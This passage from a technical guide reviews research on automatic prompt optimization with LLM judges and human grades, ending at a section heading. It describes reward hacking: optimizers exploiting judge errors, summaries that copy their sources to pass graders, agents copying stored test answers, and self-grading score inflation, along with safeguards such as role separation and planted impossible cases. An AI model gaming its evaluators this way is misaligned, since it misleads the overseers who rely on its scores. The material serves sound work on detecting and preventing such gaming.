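Kwatra and colleagues' guide combines human review with automatic graders. Its example task is summarising sections of a drug application. In the manual version, the team uploads the sections and starts with a prompt as short as "summarize". A reviewer rates each output good or bad, adds comments and clicks "Optimize", which produces a new prompt. The team then generates new outputs and repeats the review. In the guide, revision stops when more than 80% of outputs receive positive feedback, new rounds bring little improvement, and the prompt has fixed all the known problems.

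Reviewers' comments directly shape the prompt. In the example, reviewers asked for bullet points and a separate summary of each subsection, and the optimized prompt requires both.

The automatic version replaces the reviewer with four graders. They check whether the summary contains the exact chemical names, whether it is close to 100 words, how similar its text is to the source, and whether an LLM judge thinks it preserves the important facts. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or if their average score is at least 0.85. If it fails, a model rewrites the prompt and the program tries again, up to three times per section. (The guide's overview describes a different rule, which stops at a target score such as 0.8 or after ten retries, and then alerts an engineer.)

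In the published run, this loop turned a summarising prompt into one that forbids summarising. The final prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret" and requires output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". One cause was that the rewriting model was asked every time, whatever had gone wrong, for a prompt that preserves all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission".

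The passing rule didn't prevent copying. A word-for-word copy of a long section contains every chemical name, matches the source exactly and loses no facts. It fails only the length check, which gives zero to anything of 220 words or more. Three perfect scores and a zero average 0.75, and the copy passes because three graders accepted it. The last section in the log passed with an average of exactly 0.750, the score a copy would get, but the log doesn't list the separate scores, so this doesn't prove that the model copied the text.

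The graders' feedback was also vague. When a summary had the wrong length, the graders reported that its length deviated too much, but not whether it was too long or too short. When Kwatra and colleagues ran GEPA with the same graders, the resulting prompt specified about 60 words. A 60-word summary scores 0.8 on the length check, below the stated pass mark of 0.85. A reviewer who wrote "too short, aim for 100 words" would have prevented that mistake.

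### Deciding whether the prompt or the evaluator is wrong

Kwatra and colleagues recommend that a person approve new prompts in production. That person would presumably reject a summary that copies its source, but editing the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the next copied summary would still pass the automatic graders. Before acting on a human grade, the team should compare it with the automatic grade for the same output.

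| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Do nothing | Repair the evaluator and leave the prompt alone |
| Person rejects | Both may need work, since the output is bad and the judge missed it | Edit the prompt |

Suppose the extraction team's latest prompt, which excludes "local businesses", produces these outputs (again invented). The judge sees only the output and decides whether every item is well known.

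| Post | Output | Judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noma is closing and I'm heartbroken | Noma | Reject: a restaurant is a local business | Accept: the restaurant is famous |
| Saw Greta at the farmers' market | Greta Thunberg | Accept | Reject: this is probably a friend |
| Monday again, but at least there's Taylor Swift | Monday, Taylor Swift | Reject: a weekday isn't a well-known entity | Reject: same reason |
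| Messi scored twice! | Messi | Accept | Accept |

If the team skips the comparison and sends the judge's two rejections to the optimizer, the reflecting model will probably add "Never list restaurants or days of the week". The ban on days of the week fixes the Taylor Swift post, but the ban on restaurants makes the model return an empty list for the Noma post. The judge accepts the empty list because it contains nothing obscure, so its pass rate rises from two out of four to four out of four. The person still accepts only two, because they now reject the Noma list.

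Using the table, the team would send only the Monday failure straight to the optimizer. It would tell the judge that famous restaurants count, without changing the extraction prompt on that point. For the Greta post, the team would need to give the judge the post as well as the output, and add an instruction to the prompt to name a person only if it is clear from the post who is meant.

Wu and colleagues' experiments include a real case of a faulty evaluator. On a task about geometric shapes, the prompt that their judge selected scored 11.4 points lower than one selected using the correct answers. To find out why, they had the optimizer choose from a fixed set of 20 prompts. With a perfect judge, it found the best prompt by the fourth round. With the original judge, Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt it chose remained only around the sixth to eighth best. When two answers differed, that judge picked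 the right one only slightly more often than chance. Replacing it with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and changing nothing else about the optimizer, led to better prompts.

To use the table, a team has to review some of the outputs the judge accepted, because people who look only at the failures will never see the Greta post. The team should also compare its reasons with the judge's. Both can reject the same output for different faults, and then the judge's explanation may still lead to a bad edit.

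A second reviewer is useful when the person and the judge disagree, since the person can be wrong too. Singhal and colleagues asked 16 researchers and engineers to rate optimized prompts for readability and similar qualities. The raters' agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may grade outputs more consistently, particularly when there is a right answer. Still, one person's opinion is weak grounds for rewriting either the prompt or the judge.

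Even when everyone agrees an output is bad, the fault may lie outside the prompt that produced it. Databricks' agent writes a search query, retrieves documents and then answers. After the PostgreSQL comment, it adds the database's name to both the search and the answer, because a better answering prompt helps little if the search returns pages about the wrong database.

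## When scores rise and the work does not improve

If the judge mistakenly accepts a certain kind of bad output, prompts that produce more of it score higher, and the optimizer keeps them. Held-out cases help catch prompts that scored well by chance, but they offer little protection against this problem because the same judge usually grades them and makes the same mistakes.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a precise way to describe the problem. Let R(x, y) be the true quality of output y for input x, meaning the score a perfect evaluator would give, and let R̂(x, y) be the score the actual evaluator gives. Averaged over the inputs and the outputs that prompt π produces, these become

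J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] and Ĵ(π) = E[ R̂(x, y) ]

The gap between them is g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π). The optimizer sees only Ĵ, the score. The sign of trouble is a revision from πₜ to πₜ₊₁ after which

Ĵ(πₜ₊₁) > Ĵ(πₜ) but J(πₜ₊₁) < J(πₜ)

The score went up while the true quality, J, went down. Nobody can observe J directly, so a team has to estimate it from evidence the optimizer isn't using, such as an expert's review or hidden tests, which can also be wrong.

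Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator's errors instead of doing the task better. It includes cases where quality stays flat. An optimizer that keeps whatever scores best will drift towards exploiting these errors even if no part of the system has identified them. This happened with the summarising prompt that was eventually revised to forbid summarising.

### Harmless errors and harmful ones

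Suppose the extraction team's judge scores each list of entities from 0 to 1. The table uses invented figures to compare three prompts under two faulty judges. Judge A scores every list 0.1 too high. Judge B scores any list that describes its entries as "widely known" 0.3 too high, and scores all other lists accurately.

| Prompt | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
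| Adds a clearer definition of "well known" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Adds "describe every entry as widely known" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An optimizer can only exploit a judge's error if that error favours some outputs over others. Judge A misscores every list by the same amount c (R̂ = R + c), which leaves the ranking of the averages unchanged, so the optimizer still picks the best prompt. Judge B scores two of the three prompts correctly but overrates the worst one enough that the optimizer picks it.

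A constant error can still stop the loop too early if the loop has a fixed cutoff. Under Judge A, a team that stops once the score reaches 0.8 would keep the current prompt and never find the better one.

Real judges make both kinds of error. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. On a 100-point scale, Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 41 points harsher than the assistants, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 6 points harsher. But Opus's marks correlated with the assistants' marks at 0.74, compared with 0.46 for Haiku's. Opus would probably be the better judge for choosing among prompts, despite its much larger average error.

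How hard the optimizer searches also matters. Wahi works through an example with only five possible outputs, in which a program draws several outputs for each input and returns the one with the highest score. The best output has a true quality of 0.9 and scores 0.8. Two rare outputs are overrated: one has a quality of 0.4 and scores 0.92, and the other, which turns up once in 200 draws, has a quality of 0.1 and scores a perfect 1. The probabilities in the example give these averages:

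| Outputs drawn per input | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the search mostly finds good outputs, and both numbers rise. With 100 draws, it nearly always finds one of the two overrated outputs. Someone who checked the outputs early on would have approved the whole procedure.

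Quality can fall without rising first. In a second version of the example, the evaluator overrates a worthless output that makes up half of all draws. Quality drops from 0.31 to 0.18 as soon as the program draws two outputs instead of one.

### The essay experiment of 2024

When one model both writes and grades, as in Self-Refine, its scores could rise simply because author and judge have the same weaknesses. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by students. In each of five rounds, a model prompted as the judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, added an overall score, and suggested improvements. The same model, prompted as the author, then rewrote the essay.

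To measure true quality, Pan and colleagues hired 23 graders with humanities backgrounds at $25 an hour and gave them the same rubric. Three graders scored each version, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

When GPT-3.5 both rewrote the essays and judged them, it gave the originals scores similar to the human graders' but scored the rewrites much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but by less, and the human scores were rising again in the later rounds.

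The inflation depended on what each role could read. Pan and colleagues showed the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, GPT-3.5's scores were clearly inflated, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap between judge and humans was no longer statistically significant. (With 23 essays, such a gap may still be real.)

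Pan and colleagues had a copy of the judge grade each essay without the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. They suspect that author and judge exploit the same misreadings of the rubric because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the copy was also the same model and had the same rubric. Something about sharing the conversation made the difference, and the experiment doesn't show what. A team can use the same check, which takes one fresh model call per output.

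### Newer models as judges

Alexander's study of November 2026 repeats that experiment's basic arrangement with newer models. Each of the seven models wrote a data science project, which consisted of a short paper about the results and the code to download and analyse the dataset. A grader marked the project on 26 rubric items, and the writer revised it twice. Every model graded the work of every model, including its own.

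On a 100-point scale, models scored their own final projects an average of about 9 points higher than the other six models did. Haiku 4.5 scored itself 37 points higher and Gemini 3.8 Flash 23 points higher, while Opus 5.5 scored itself 7 points lower and GPT-6 Sol 3 points lower. Part of this variation reflects how leniently each model grades in general, since the models that graded themselves leniently tended to grade the others leniently too.

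The average score rose from 59% to 76% over the three rounds, and much of that gain also appeared in other graders' scores. The six models that hadn't written a project gave its first version 58% on average and its final version 73%. When the writers revised twice without feedback, they reached 65%, so nearly half of the improvement came from having more time to work. Small changes in score were hard to distinguish from grading noise. When the same grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in the last round were within that range.

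No people graded these projects, and a high mark may not have meant the work was sound. Alexander took one high-scoring project, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had every model grade each copy. Replacing the real data with random numbers cut the average from 95% to 14%, although Haiku 4.5 still gave that copy 100%. The other faults barely lowered the average. A wrong main result in the headline reduced it to 92%, as did test scripts that tested nothing. An optimizer using these grades would have received only a small penalty for either fault.

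Peer-review scores can rise even when the editor is told to change only the surface of a paper. In *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 papers and then edited them in response to its own reviews, with instructions to make no substantive changes. After ten rounds, 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% lower. Reviewing the unedited papers again raised 27% of the scores and lowered 28%, so the effect of editing was real but small. Permission to invent results raised scores less than cosmetic editing did, perhaps because the invented parts contradicted the rest of the paper or because the model rarely used the permission. No human reviewed the edited versions, so some of the higher scores may have been deserved.

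*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) provides a firmer test because it used hidden tests to measure whether the work was correct. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks. Half of each solution's score came from the share of visible tests it passed, and half from the verdict of a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, set up as a popular evaluation package's documentation recommends. In each of 12 rounds, the program generated eight solutions and kept the two highest-scoring ones as the starting point for the next round.

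One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 solutions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. These solutions also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which do not touch, and the visible tests contained no such case. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did, but gave it as a reason for full marks.

The judge, Opus 4.8, also misunderstood the task. When Gozel asked it to solve the task itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and as a judge it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 solutions. A stronger model is therefore not automatically a safer judge. A team can check beforehand, for a few pence, whether its judge can do the task.

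Gozel then made the judge write its own solution before seeing any others, and had it accept only solutions that matched. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), where this defence comes from, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers with it, compared with 71.9% when it reasoned with the answer already in view. On Gozel's interval task, the number of solutions that fooled the judge fell to zero. On a second task, reading durations written as text, it rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong and the search copied its mistake. The other two tasks were too easy to show any gap, so the evidence comes from only two small problems. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also reports, on a larger set of coding problems, that writing a solution first helped the judges that could solve the task and hurt the one that couldn't.

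### Three failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such loops running for months on real work, mostly reviewing contracts and compliance documents, but also assessing some code. As in Gozel's experiment, judges sometimes detected a fault but misjudged it. One gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, both of which would have worried a human expert. It praised the error handling as defensive. The incidents in which an optimizer was acting on the scores are more instructive.

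In the first case, an agent flagged problem clauses in contracts and explained each decision, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

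Some of those extra passes may have been deserved, since Wahi also reports that this kind of judge had failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase. But once every explanation contains the right words, the score no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad, so it can't guide the optimizer to improve the reasoning further.

The second incident began with a wrong label. A program that converted reviewers' comments into reference answers looked for specific text in each record. If that text was missing, the program marked the clause as acceptable, whatever the reviewer had written. It therefore labelled one agreement compliant even though the agreement lacked tax clauses required by the law of its jurisdiction. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the flag as a false alarm. The optimizer responded by deleting the tax rules from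 the prompt, which left a gap in every later review.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Melcer and colleagues that false reference answers did little harm to optimized prompts. One likely reason is that their optimizer mostly wrote general advice, whereas this prompt already contained a specific correct rule that the wrong label contradicted. Strong models can also abandon correct work when feedback is wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected results of two test cases in each of 184 programming problems and gave models a failed test as feedback after each attempt. Both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up with fewer correct programs than they started with. They more often reinterpreted the problem and solved a different one, and seldom hard-coded the false result.

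The third failure came from an error handler, not from a model's misjudgment. In an early prototype, the optimizer was revising the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and the metric was the judge's average distance from reference scores. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose instead of scores, the program that read its output found no score, and the error handler silently filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the prompt that had no rubric.

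When a judge's errors are large, giving every piece of code the same score can produce a lower average error than using the judge. If the reference scores are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 5 and 4, its average error is 1.33. Answering 3 every time reduces the average error to 0.67 without assessing the code. Good work could also score zero, because a revised prompt returned correct findings as a list and the scoring script, which expected a different format, crashed. Both problems came from ordinary code that nobody had thought of as part of the metric.

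Wahi's other incidents include agents that found stored answers to the test cases and copied them.

### Wahi's safeguards

The system that came out of these incidents, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no model can both propose a change and apply it:

1. A critic reads the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not write any prompt text.
2. An optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit. It can't run tests.
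3. Mechanical checks accept or reject the edit.
4. A reviewing model, called the Teacher, reads the edit and judges whether it is clear, workable and general.
5. A coordinating agent, the only one with tools, applies the edit and reruns the cases. If the pass rate has fallen, it restores the old prompt.

Separating the roles addresses the conflict of interest in a model approving its own edits, and it keeps stored answers away from the models that write and review edits. It doesn't make the Teacher reliable, because the Teacher is also a language model, reading text that another model wrote to get its approval. After a rejection, the optimizer can try again up to three times and keeps a record of the objections, so it may learn what this Teacher tends to approve. Wahi acknowledges that this repeats, on a small scale, the problem the system is meant to solve.

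The mechanical checks can overrule the Teacher, but the Teacher can't overrule them. They reject an edit that adds more than one example, changes more than two instructions (the normal limit), tells the system to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format. The format check addresses the scoring script's crash on a list. Persuasive wording can't get an edit past these checks, but they catch only the problems somebody thought to write a rule for. They also can't distinguish a real policy from a memorised one. A limit on contract length could be worded identically whether it came from a professional standard or the optimizer inferred it from three failed cases, so the Teacher still has to decide which it is.

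To catch memorisation, the system sets aside a fixed set of held-out cases at the start, and the coordinating agent shares only their overall pass rate. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, which could easily be luck, although Wahi regards the result as sound evidence of a general improvement. Most suites had only four to eight held-out cases, or none. The preamble full of standard terms would probably have passed this test too, since it raises the same judge's scores on new contracts as well as old ones.

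The last safeguard started as an authoring mistake. One test case required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, so an agent that passed must have got it from somewhere else. Wahi now plants a case like this in each suite and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. This can detect leaked answers even when nobody knows how they leaked, but it misses them if the agent fails the planted case. It also misses flattery of the judge, which can raise a score a lot without making it perfect. In the companion paper, Wahi adds that impossible cases should stay out of the main quality score. It would also be wise to keep them away from the critic, which might otherwise write a rule to satisfy them.

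Over about 50 iterations, Wahi counted 13 interventions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the system to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The rubric became a placeholder | 1 |
| The system passed an impossible case | 1 |

The first row is the most informative. The Teacher had read and approved all six of those edits before running the prompt on real cases exposed the problems. One edit had cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The other rows are weaker evidence. The two edits with too many examples seem to have followed the optimizer's own guidelines, which allowed three. The placeholder is counted as an automatic intervention, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. None of the 13 interventions involved an edit that raised the score by imitating the judge, which is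 the failure that an automatic gate based on the score is least able to detect.

The evidence as a whole has other weaknesses. The ten suites had between 9 and 100 cases, most of them under 20, and each pass rate came from a single run. All the models belonged to one family. For the code suite, human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on those scores had labelled the rest. Wahi released neither the software nor the data, and did not run the same loops without the safeguards for comparison. The incidents show that these failures occur in real use, but not how often they occur or how many the safeguards prevent.

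### Asking a different judge

A team needs an evaluator with different faults to notice that a prompt has been fitted to one judge's preferences. People are the obvious choice (a human audit caught Wahi's gutted prompt), but a second model is cheaper. Wu and colleagues used this check on their own optimizer, which had relied on a Llama 3.3 judge to improve question-answering prompts. They took ten prompts from their optimizer and ten from a rival method, then had judges from other model families score the same outputs against reference answers. Their optimizer's prompts stayed ahead under every judge. The lead therefore did not come only from the Llama judge's preferences, though judges from different families can still share a preference, such as one for long answers.

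Optimizing against a stricter judge does not necessarily produce better prompts. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) used ProTeGi to improve prompts for legal questions, once with a lenient judge and once with a strict one. The strict judge led to narrow prompts fitted to particular cases. Prompts optimized for the lenient judge did better under the strict judge than the other way round, and sometimes beat prompts optimized for the strict judge itself. The study used only two judges, so the result may depend as much on the particular models as on their strictness. A judge's instructions can also matter as much as its model. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, changing one word made Llama and Mistral judges switch from rejecting too many programs to accepting far too many.

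Combining several evaluators makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of reward models (models trained to score outputs) substantially reduced this exploitation, both in selecting among outputs and in training a model's weights. Wahi warns against assuming the same benefit for a panel of judges in a prompt-revision loop, because repeated optimization against the same panel can find the mistakes its members share.

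### Errors in weights, in selection and in prompts

The same faulty evaluator can do damage when training uses its scores to change the model's weights, when a program selects the highest-scoring of several outputs, or when an optimizer rewrites the prompt to raise the score. The table follows Wahi's comparison.

| | Weights | Selection | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's parameters | Which output the user receives | The instructions and examples |
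| Where the error stays | In the trained model | In the scorer, which may repeat it each time | In a text that accompanies every input |
| How easily people can inspect it | They can hardly read parameters | They can compare chosen and rejected outputs | They can read the text, but not always predict its effect |
| How to undo it | Go back to an earlier version of the model | Change the scorer or the number of outputs | Restore the earlier prompt |

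Changes to a prompt are easy to inspect and undo. Anyone who compared the old and new versions of the contract prompt could have seen that the preamble had been added or the tax rules removed, and quickly restored the old text. Training can teach a model a similar trick without leaving such a readable record. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained a model on rubric scores, and the model's answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. The judge often accepted these claims. Scores fell when the judge was told to ignore them and quote the passage that met each requirement. The same instruction would be just as easy to add to a judge in a prompt loop.

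Reading the prompt is not enough, though. The trivia about honey and the Nile looked harmless but ruined GPT-5 Mini's maths. An error in a prompt also affects every later input, as the deletion of the tax rules did.

It is tempting to think that small edits limit the damage. For selection there is a mathematical limit of this kind. If d measures how far the probabilities of the outputs have moved from the original ones (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then choosing the best of n outputs gives

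d ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

and, when quality and score both lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them can change by at most 2√(d/2). The guarantee is weak. It allows a change of up to 0.62 with two outputs, and with four it allows more than 1, which rules out very little. For prompts there is no comparable limit based on the length of an edit, because one added line can change nearly every output and a long addition may change hardly any.

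Staying close to the original behaviour does not always help either. In the example with five outputs, Wahi also modelled a prompt as a limited change to the output probabilities. When the evaluator overrated only rare outputs, the change was too small to favour them completely, and true quality ended at 0.60. The same limited change lowered true quality to 0.04, with a score of 0.87, when the evaluator overrated the common worthless output. These figures come from made-up probabilities, so they cannot be used to estimate how often either case occurs.

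There is some evidence that training finds better loopholes than prompt search does. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) rewarded models in simulated regulatory settings and examined which loopholes they exploited. Reinforcement learning rediscovered more loopholes that lawmakers had since closed than methods that left the weights unchanged, and its strategies were more specific and feasible. EvoPrompt, which evolves prompts, produced the most severe strategies, but many were implausible. This is only one study, and a prompt optimizer that reads detailed feedback may find a simple exploit, such as the preamble of standard terms, sooner than training would.

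Many systems use more than one of these routes. A team might optimize a prompt, add BestOfN to pick among its outputs, and later train a smaller model on the outputs that scored best. If the new prompt produces more of a kind of answer that the metric scores too highly, BestOfN will select that kind more often, and the smaller model will learn to produce it. Restoring the old prompt will not correct the smaller model, because the error is in its weights.

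## Building and revising the evaluator from human grades

Restoring an old prompt undoes a bad edit but leaves the evaluator that rewarded it unchanged, so the next search may well find the same weakness. The extraction team will probably have to add checks as well as correct known mistakes, such as the judge's rejection of Noma. The first set of checks usually misses something, because few people can list every error a model might make before seeing some of its outputs.

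Human grades can guide these changes, but a person may grade only a few dozen outputs, and the evaluator then has to apply the same standards to thousands.

### Assertions from a prompt's history

The edits people make to a prompt by hand record many of the faults they found. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses these edits to write assertions automatically. In its example, a developer at a streaming service writes a prompt for notes that recommend films to customers. One version asks for a concise note, the next sets a limit of 100 words, and the last tells the model not to mention race or other sensitive attributes. Each added instruction suggests a check, because the model may still ignore the instruction on some inputs.

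SPADE gives GPT-4 the changes between versions of a prompt. GPT-4 first describes possible assertions in words, then writes them as Python functions, some of which call a language model. A few edits can produce more than 50 assertions, many of them redundant or too vague to use. The developer therefore labels some outputs as good or bad, and SPADE looks for the smallest set of assertions that catches enough of the bad outputs without failing too many good ones.

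With few labels, this selection can discard useful checks. If every labelled note is under 100 words, the length check catches nothing and looks worthless. SPADE can still keep such a check if no other selected assertion covers the same fault. On nine real applications with about 75 examples each, this version chose 14% fewer assertions and lowered the rate of false failures by 21% compared with simpler methods.

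A prompt's history contains only the faults that its author noticed and tried to fix. It also becomes unreliable once an optimizer edits the prompt. If the optimizer added "Never list restaurants" to satisfy a faulty judge, SPADE could turn that mistake into a permanent check.

### How EvalGen works

EvalGen, the 2024 tool that helps people build assertions from their grades, adapts SPADE's method but asks the developer what to check. It works like this:

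1. The developer lets GPT-4 suggest criteria from the prompt, writes some by hand, or grades at least five outputs first.
2. The developer edits the list of criteria and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should check each one.
3. GPT-4 writes one or more candidate assertions for each criterion. EvalGen runs each candidate on the outputs as soon as it is ready, and drops any that crash.
4. Meanwhile, the developer reads outputs one at a time and marks each "good" or "bad".
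5. When the developer stops, EvalGen selects the candidate for each criterion that agrees best with the grades. The developer can set a limit on how many good outputs an assertion may fail.
6. A report card shows how well the selected assertions agree with the grades. The developer can then run them on all the outputs.

Several candidates are useful because GPT-4 may call a function that doesn't exist or interpret a criterion differently from the developer. Grading during the wait takes the developer little extra time.

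EvalGen also decides which outputs to show. It estimates each assertion's selectivity, which is the share of outputs that pass. Failing an assertion that nearly everything passes is a stronger sign of trouble than failing one that nearly everything fails. If f(e) is 1 when output e passes assertion f and 0 when it fails, the suspicion score is

σ(e) = Σ selectivity(f) × (1 − f(e))

An output that fails one assertion with a 90% pass rate and another with a 20% pass rate scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. (The published formula has f(e) where this one has 1 − f(e), but that would add up the pass rates of the assertions an output passes, contradicting the explanation beside it.) EvalGen alternates between high and low scores to get a mix of good and bad outputs. In a test with 16 grades, choosing outputs by score gave much more predictable results than random sampling.

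A single grade for the whole output is quick to give, but it doesn't record how the output did on each criterion. If the developer marks an output "good", EvalGen assumes that it meets every criterion, so any assertion that fails it must be wrong. A "bad" grade doesn't show which criterion the output broke. If the developer rejects an output of acceptable length because it invented a fact, a perfect length check will pass it and seem to have missed a bad output.

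### Coverage, false failures and alignment

Shankar and colleagues measure a set of assertions with two rates. For both, an output fails the set if it fails any assertion in it.

coverage = bad outputs that fail / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail / all good outputs

They combine these into a score called alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate (FFR):

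alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + 1 − FFR)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either number is low. A set of assertions that fails every output has perfect coverage but a false failure rate of 1, so its alignment is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%. One passage in the paper describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate itself, which would raise the score of assertions that fail good outputs. But the published figures fit the formula above, which uses 1 minus the false failure rate.

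Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two tasks: extracting facts from doctors' conversations with patients without revealing personal details, and writing product descriptions from each product's details and customer reviews. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs / all outputs | 27 / 84 | 27 / 84 | 49 / 100 | 49 / 100 |
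| Assertions selected | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

For EvalGen's product assertions, one minus the false failure rate is 0.61, so

alignment = 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.89 / 1.34 ≈ 66%

EvalGen needed fewer assertions than SPADE in both tasks and caught more bad product descriptions, although it received only 16 grades per task and SPADE received all the available grades. SPADE's extra assertions included a check for a neutral tone in the medical summaries, which the researchers had not wanted. SPADE checked for negative remarks about a product with code that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used an LLM judge that could recognise other wordings.

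The comparison favours EvalGen in one respect, because the same researchers chose its criteria and graded the outputs, so the criteria probably reflected what they were grading for. The tool is meant to be used this way, but a developer who is less sure of the criteria may benefit less from it.

Even the better set of assertions would be a doubtful guide for an optimizer. An alignment of 66% means that the assertions fail about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and 20 of the 51 good ones, so more than a third of the failures sent to the reflecting model would be false. The problem grows as the prompt improves. If only five outputs in 100 were bad and both rates stayed the same, the assertions would fail about four bad outputs and 37 good ones. Nine out of ten failures would then be false, even though alignment would still be 66%.

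Coverage estimates are also imprecise when there are few grades. If half of 16 graded outputs are bad, coverage is estimated from only eight outputs, and an estimate of 73% has a standard error of about 16 points. EvalGen also selects assertions and tests them on the same grades, so its report card tends to be too favourable, like an optimizer's best validation score. The figures in the table are more reliable because they cover all the outputs.

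### Nine practitioners and their changing criteria

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The practitioners evaluated outputs from GPT-3.5, which had been asked to extract well-known entities from 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the suggested criteria matched their own. They were less sure that the finished assertions agreed with their grades, giving a median rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, with answers ranging from 1 to 6.

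Some of the disagreement came from criteria with more than one meaning. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. One participant thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model should leave Nike out. Another wanted Nike listed without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same assertion, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second. More grades would not have helped the first participant, because EvalGen can choose only among the candidates that GPT-4 writes, and all of these interpreted the criterion the same way.

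The participants' own standards also changed, and this criteria drift took two forms. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first rejected any list with an exception. After seeing how much the lists varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

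Both forms of drift make earlier grades unreliable. An output that passed before the developer added a criterion may now be bad, and a list with two proper nouns and one ordinary word goes from bad to good when the criterion requires most items, rather than all, to be proper nouns. If the developer keeps the old grades, EvalGen will look for assertions that fit a mixture of two standards. One participant made this worse by marking outputs "bad" just to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues suggest that people regrade outputs after changing a criterion, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading.

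The order of work matters too. Two participants graded some outputs before choosing criteria, and found rules they couldn't have taken from the prompt. Several others wished they had done the same, and one said the tool should make everyone read at least 20 examples first.

When checking the finished assertions, only one participant looked through the outputs for faults the assertions had missed. The rest looked mainly at outputs that had failed an assertion, to see whether the assertion was right. This kind of review would miss a case like the Greta post, so repeated corrections based on it will tend to make the evaluator easier to pass.

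Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if the participants had graded for another hour or two. They argue that people changed their criteria in response to particular outputs, so the different outputs from a new model or an edited prompt can lead people to change them again. They compare this with the law, where courts keep having to work out what a rule means as new cases arise, and mention the US Supreme Court justice who wrote of obscenity that he knew it when he saw it. Following the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, they add that such a judgement can be subjective without being irrational.

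A single session can't show whether people's criteria ever settle, because the results would look the same if the criteria stopped changing after a few hundred outputs. But the argument that they never settle is somewhat plausible for automatic prompt optimization, because every edit the optimizer keeps may produce outputs that nobody has seen before.

### Refinement or overfitting

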